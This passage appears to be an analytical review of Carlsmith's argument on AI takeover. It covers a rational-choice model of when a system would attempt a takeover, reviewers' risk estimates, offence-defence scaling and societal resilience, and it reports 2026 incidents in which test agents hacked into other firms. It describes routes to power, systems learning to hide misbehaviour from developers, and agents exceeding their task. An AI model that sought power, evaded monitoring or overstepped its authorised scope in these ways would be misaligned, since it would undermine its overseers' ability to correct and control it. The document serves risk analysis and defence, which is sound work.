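The leading systems might take over using only one or two of the mechanisms on Carlsmith's list, but they would need extraordinary abilities. A worldwide loss of control within five years would probably involve nearly all the mechanisms. The systems could then be less capable, but people would have to fail to stop them in many places at once. In both cases, speed makes up for the weakness Carlsmith saw in the slow version, so his argument is much weaker if AI systems gain power gradually.

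The loss would also have to be permanent. Human empires have fallen partly because rulers die and their successors quarrel. An AI system could keep copies of itself and might hold power for much longer, but it would still face rivals, breakdowns and its own mistakes. Thorstad, who reviewed the 2021 report and wrote the later critique, doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

### Whether a system would try to take over

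How easy it is to gain power affects how much of it an AI system would seek. Carlsmith gave this little attention in 2021, as he later acknowledged, but it is the main subject of his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He assumes for simplicity that a system weighs its options rationally, and considers five things that would affect its decision to attempt a takeover:

- how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful alternative;
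- how much it would value the world it controlled afterwards;
- how much it would dislike what it had to do to succeed, such as lying or killing;
- how likely it thought it was to succeed;
- how much it would dislike having tried and failed.

The system has reason to attempt a takeover if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, where p is the chance of success, S is the value to the system of a successful takeover after subtracting its dislike of the methods, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best peaceful alternative. If S is 100, F is 0 and B is 90, the system needs a better than 90% chance of success. If failure is much worse for it, so that F is −100, it needs better than 95%.

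When success is almost certain, S only has to be slightly greater than B. Bostrom imagined a system that had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to keep checking that it had. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows how easy Bostrom assumed a takeover would be. If the system had to risk everything for a little extra certainty about one paperclip, it would have good reason not to attempt a takeover.

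Closing a route can reduce a system's reasons to attempt a takeover as well as its chance of success. Developers might train a system to avoid lying or killing, but a system with many routes to power could choose one that its training had not ruled out. If only a few routes were open, developers would have a better chance of making the system averse to all of them. For example, if better security made hacking useless, a system might have to deceive people to gain power, and a strong aversion to deception could then be enough to stop it.

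Takeover is also less attractive if several systems with different goals have to cooperate, since each would probably get only a share of the power. Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments for AI risk have given too little attention to this case.

Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting a catastrophic amount fits well with this framework. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to take over the world. To accept humanity's disempowerment, a system would have to care far too little about what happened to people, or care so much about something else that it would sacrifice them for an achievable gain. In Carlsmith's terms, it would need very weak inhibitions or very strong ambition, unless it had almost nothing to lose by taking over.

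This makes a deliberate attempt to take over the world less likely, but it does less to rule out attempts at smaller gains. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies when a system considers stealing money or avoiding shutdown. The reward is smaller, but so are the difficulty and perhaps the punishment for failing. Many systems could therefore have good reason to take a little power even if none had reason to attempt a takeover.

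### The reviewers' estimates

The people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, including the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Wallace and the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed widely about the fifth premise. The table shows Carlsmith's overall estimate recalculated with each reviewer's credence in place of his 40% and his other five numbers unchanged. Those five multiply to about 0.128, so the total is 0.128 times the credence in the fifth premise. The last column gives each person's own overall estimate of the risk by 2070.

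| Reviewer | Credence in fifth premise | Total with Carlsmith's other numbers | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 6.4% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 64% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Wallace | 75% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Lifland | 80% | 10.3% | 30% |
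| Kokotajlo | 95% | 12.2% | 65% |

Two anonymous reviewers also gave very different estimates, 90% and much less than 1%. Soares gave no separate figure for the fifth premise. He used a shorter version of the argument and put the chance that deployed, misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe at 95%.

Changing only the probability of the fifth premise gives totals from about 0.06% to 12%. Without Thorstad's estimate, the lowest total in the table is 2.6%. The reviewers' own totals vary far more because they also disagree about the other premises. Wallace, for example, thought disempowerment fairly likely once misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, but saw only a 10% chance that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070.

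The credences in the second column are hard to compare because each reviewer had to imagine a world in which the first four premises were true. Kokotajlo thought that world quite likely, while Thorstad thought it almost impossible, since he gave the third premise, about the difficulty of alignment, a credence of 0.1%. His 0.5% is therefore conditional on events he was nearly sure would not happen.

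It is hard to tell from the size of the earlier disaster alone whether permanent disempowerment would follow. Garfinkel pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage might come from a pandemic, a financial crash or a policy that slowed economic growth, and that some of these would be much more worrying signs than others. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any damage, for example by building a successful economy of their own.

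Aschenbrenner expected people to fight hard against an AI system with terrible aims and probably to win, so he thought a system that did take over would probably have aims people could tolerate, such as maximising economic output but neglecting opera. He mostly left such mild cases out of his 20%, and then gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Carlsmith, by contrast, thought that in most worlds where the first five premises were true, people would have wanted to stop the AI systems but been unable to.

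## Whether weakness today shows weakness later

Carlsmith's list describes weak points that existed in 2021, but his fifth premise concerns the time when misaligned APS systems begin to do enormous damage, which could be as late as 2070. People might fix many of those weak points before then. For example, hospitals run badly protected computers today, but they might secure them before such systems exist.

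### The objection

How easily AI systems could gain power depends on their abilities as well as on society's defences. A list of today's weak points describes only the defences, possibly many years before they matter.

Carlsmith allowed for stronger defences by tying "advanced" capability to the world of 2021. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who read his list as a forecast.

It also proves less than it may seem to. Weakness today doesn't establish weakness later, but it doesn't establish strength later either. An optimist needs some reason to expect defences to keep up with AI systems, and there are four main candidates:

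- Organisations improve their defences anyway, because of ordinary crime and accidents.
- Defenders get AI too.
- Serious incidents lead people to make repairs.
- Institutions change, so that a successful attack does less harm.

Today's weak points are some evidence of future weakness, because many last for decades. Criminals were sending fake messages to steal passwords in the 1990s, and the method still works.

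### How quickly people make repairs

Some improvement will happen even if no one plans for dangerous AI. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) says that improving enough will probably take foresight, deliberate action and considerable investment.

Computer security shows why more effort in one place may not help. The number of known flaws open at any time is roughly the number people find each month multiplied by the number of months each one stays open. With invented numbers:

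| Flaws found per month | Time each stays open | Open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 months | 200 |
| 1,000 | 6 days (0.2 months) | 200 |
| 1,000 | 2 months | 2,000 |

If AI makes both finding and fixing software flaws ten times as fast, the number of open flaws stays the same, but if only finding them speeds up, the number rises tenfold. This is a real danger because organisations often install patches much more slowly than AI can write them.

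This calculation counts a trivial flaw the same as one that opens a bank's payment system. It also leaves out unreported flaws, which an attacker may already know about. A program has a limited number of flaws, so a long quiet period could follow a burst of discoveries, unless new code keeps adding flaws.

The average repair time can also be misleading. Suppose 95% of organisations install a patch within a day and the other 5% take a year. The average is about 19 days, but one organisation in twenty remains open to attack for a year. A power-seeking system looking for somewhere to run copies of itself could choose those organisations.

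### When attackers and defenders both improve

Security scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether a given investment helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined how this balance changes when both sides invest more. Carlsmith cites the paper in his entry on hacking, and Garfinkel later reviewed Carlsmith's report.

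In their model of hacking, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have A × (1 − D/N) useful flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. For a system with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
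| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has fewer and fewer left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but did not extend the fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. They think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

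The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack, and on almost nothing getting through a fully covered point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet both conditions. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile. If ten missiles meet ten interceptors, about two get through, but if a hundred meet a hundred, about twenty do. A defender could avoid this only by launching so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

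Even for software, more investment helps defenders only if they invest too. If the attacker finds 50 of the 100 flaws and the defender doesn't look, the attacker has 50 to use instead of 25. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag in security, raises this problem with the model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use similar AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders, while new code would help the attackers by adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour attackers in the short run, other things being equal, and defenders in the long run if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

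In his reply to Aschenbrenner, which Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith called defences that don't rely on aligned APS systems "a temporary fix if it works at all", because misaligned systems would keep improving. But if defenders have fixed every flaw in a program, or proved that a certain kind of flaw can't occur, a cleverer attacker gains nothing by looking for those flaws. Carlsmith's reply is therefore too pessimistic about some software, although the attacker could still try the rest of the network.

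The reply is much more convincing for routes that depend on deceiving people. A software maker can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every customer, but there is no equivalent fix for people who trust too easily. An accountant who learns to distrust one kind of video call may believe the next kind, and new employees have to learn from the beginning. Procedures are more dependable than suspicion, because requiring a second approval for every large payment gives a company some protection even when the accountant is fooled.

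Biology may also favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an AI that is very good at predicting proteins but can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that work on defensive AI can speed up attacks, since a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

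### Repairs after serious incidents

Carlsmith thought that each harmful AI failure people contained could result in wider changes. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and a frightening enough case might lead to a worldwide ban that would have seemed impossible before. He called these responses corrective feedback loops.

There is some historical precedent for people limiting their use of a technology. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have also avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

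Aschenbrenner thought society was, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. He pointed out that the United States had halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic. No country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, in 2020. He thought these trials could have made vaccines available at least six months earlier and given a country that ran them a huge competitive advantage. Carlsmith accepted that such caution was helpful, but mentioned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as an example of too little caution.

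These cases show that fear can overcome commercial incentives, but not that the resulting action will be well chosen. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power was plausibly harmful overall. Cloning is also an easy case, because a country that refuses to clone people loses little money or military strength, whereas one that gave up advanced AI could lose a great deal of both.

Aschenbrenner imagined people shutting down a rogue system after a bad scare, then agreeing to stop building such systems while they used narrower AI to work on alignment. Carlsmith doubted that many systems would be dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into halting a profitable industry but too weak to succeed.

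Carlsmith also described several ways feedback loops could fail even without a sudden jump in ability. One is a high "alignment tax", the researchers' term for the extra resources or lost performance involved in making a system safe. Careful developers would then fall behind careless ones, as would people using safe systems for defence. A misaligned system might also wait to seek power until other systems had already thrown society into disorder.

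### Why warnings may not be enough

Carlsmith expected weaker systems to provide what he called warning shots, cases of misaligned power-seeking that people can contain. A weak system is easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch it. He preferred these cases to come early, when they would do less harm and leave more time to find a solution.

Carlsmith quotes Garfinkel's more hopeful view from 2020. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably they won't go on building systems that keep failing in horrible ways.

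Carlsmith gave three reasons not to rely on this, including that people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it and that a quick repair may hide the cause. For example, if developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Garfinkel summarised a similar danger in his review, that developers might change their methods in response to past disasters without doing much to prevent the next generation of systems from causing new ones.

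More capable systems may also show fewer warning signs, whether or not their objectives have improved, because they can better predict which attempts to gain power will fail. Developers could then wrongly conclude that the earlier incidents came from a lack of intelligence. In the worst case, a system might learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught, so developers would have hardly any period of open misbehaviour to learn from.

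A long period without incidents could mean either that the repairs worked or that the systems had become more careful. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on incidents to improve defences. Developers would need another way to tell which had happened, such as examining a system's objectives directly.

Finally, some developers may carry on despite the warnings because they think the risk is small or the rewards are worth it. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and senior government officials began to pay attention in the late 1960s. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later.

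Carlsmith acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate than harm from climate change and easier to trace to whoever caused it. Aschenbrenner objected that climate change was too small a threat for the comparison. He argued that AI might well do damage on that scale, but that people would respond far more strongly to an attempt to take over the world, as they did when they stopped the Nazis. Both comparisons are useful, because an openly hostile AI system would probably meet fierce resistance, while one that made money for its users and quietly broke rules would be more like a source of carbon emissions.

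In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of security tests and into other organisations' computers. These incidents resemble the warning shots Carlsmith described, but they are imperfect examples because the testers had asked the agents to hack, and the agents may have taken that task too far. Developers and AISI responded with pauses, closer monitoring and tighter controls. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in the following months, as one would expect from Carlsmith's third reason.

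### Making institutions more resilient

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides measures that could reduce susceptibility into three groups. Avoidance makes dangerous uses of AI less likely, defence blocks or limits the initial harm, and remedy reduces the damage that follows. If an AI system tried to steal from a bank, an identity check might keep it from opening an account, a payment limit might limit how much it stole, and insurance might repay the victims.

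Remedies work only while people still have the power to apply them. Backups and emergency funds could keep a trillion dollars of damage from becoming two trillion, and they would make threats against a power grid less effective. But they would not help once people had permanently lost control, as the fifth premise describes.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could withstand shocks from AI, discusses the tension between restoring an institution to its old form and changing it. After an attack on an automated dam, for instance, the owner could reinstall the same software or put people back at the controls. Reinstalling the software would be quicker but would leave the same weakness in place.

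In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They see alignment as only one of many protections, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

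They expect AI to change society at a pace set mainly by people and organisations, even if its abilities improve quickly. This could give people more time to adapt, because companies would also be slow to give AI control of their money and machinery. But slow organisations also take longer to repair things. A committee that delays an automated factory by two years may also delay its security upgrade, which would give attackers more time to exploit any weaknesses.

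Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research without people. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If that remains true, explosive growth in AI's abilities is less likely, and feedback loops have more time to work. They plan to repeat the tests, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

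Funding for resilience is starting to appear. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI. The money will protect people only once it is spent on measures that work.

### How society could become weaker

The objection that today's weak points don't establish future weakness applies equally to today's strong points. Many current protections exist because people still do most of the work, and automation could remove those protections.

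Organisations in the United States may already be adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that this is happening in critical infrastructure, where AI is rapidly becoming part of core functions.

Better security at each site may not make up for a larger number of sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 automated plants and an AI system could take over 2% of them, or 20. If the number of plants grows to 10,000 and better security halves the share to 1%, the system could take over 100, five times as many as before.

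A company that dismisses the staff who could run a plant by hand also becomes more susceptible, even if its computers have not changed.

### What has changed since 2021

The years since Carlsmith published his report provide a partial test, but "attackers have gained" can mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that the balance between offense and defense can refer to the damage an attack does, how vulnerable a target is, or how difficult an attack is to carry out. The table uses difficulty, and shows whether each route would be easier for the best AI systems now than in 2021.

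| Mechanisms | What has helped AI systems | What has helped defenders | Who has gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models can break into well-protected test networks | AI finds and repairs flaws in bulk, and proofs rule some out | AI systems, for now |
| Secrecy | Models have become slightly better at evading detection | Testers monitor agents more closely | Unclear |
| Computing power and copies | The same performance needs much less computing power, and models pass more replication tests | Developers have shown they can quickly restrict their own machines | AI systems |
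| Money and hired labour | Software can hire people and make some payments directly | Identity checks and competition still limit what agents earn | AI systems, slightly |
| Machinery, technology and weapons | Factories have more robots, and general-purpose models can control some of them | Manual controls have limited the harm from attacks | AI systems, though mostly in tests |
| Social influence | AI is more persuasive than human experts in text | Courts and platforms can respond, but usually after the event | AI systems |

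The computing power needed for a given level of performance is falling especially fast. At the low estimate of a threefold improvement each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. Monitoring for unauthorised copies has not improved at a comparable rate.

Some routes have clearly become easier for AI systems to use than they were in 2021, which is evidence against the idea that defences will keep pace automatically. But the best AI systems of 2021 could do very little along most of these routes, so almost any progress since then would count as a gain.

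A fairer test of susceptibility would be whether a system of the same ability would gain more or less power now than in the past. The answer probably differs by route to power. A system that is mediocre at hacking would find fewer easy flaws in software that AI has recently searched, but it could still get into the many organisations that haven't installed the patches. It would also find more robots to control, more websites that accept its orders and more companies willing to let it act for them. By this test, defenders have made much more progress with software than with anything else.

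Five years is also only about a tenth of the period Carlsmith was considering. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers do well at first and defenders do well later, so an early lead for attackers in hacking fits both the hopeful view and the gloomy one. Once defenders have searched most important software, it will be easier to tell the two views apart by whether break-ins become rarer.

### The European Union's response

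Governments have also begun to respond. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the summer's incidents the first test of those rules. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information about models that had entered other organisations' systems. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked the AI company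 Hugging Face and three other firms, and that officials were still considering OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December.

The Commission may not have the authority it needs. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover safety tests. If they are right, the law would be weakest in the laboratories where people first test the most capable systems. Legislators could change the exemption, but that would take time.

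An investigation and a large fine could give developers a strong reason to contain their agents better, which is the kind of feedback loop Carlsmith had in mind. But the Commission may open its investigations only about five months after the July incidents, while the companies restricted their own systems within days or weeks. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have roughly doubled in those five months.
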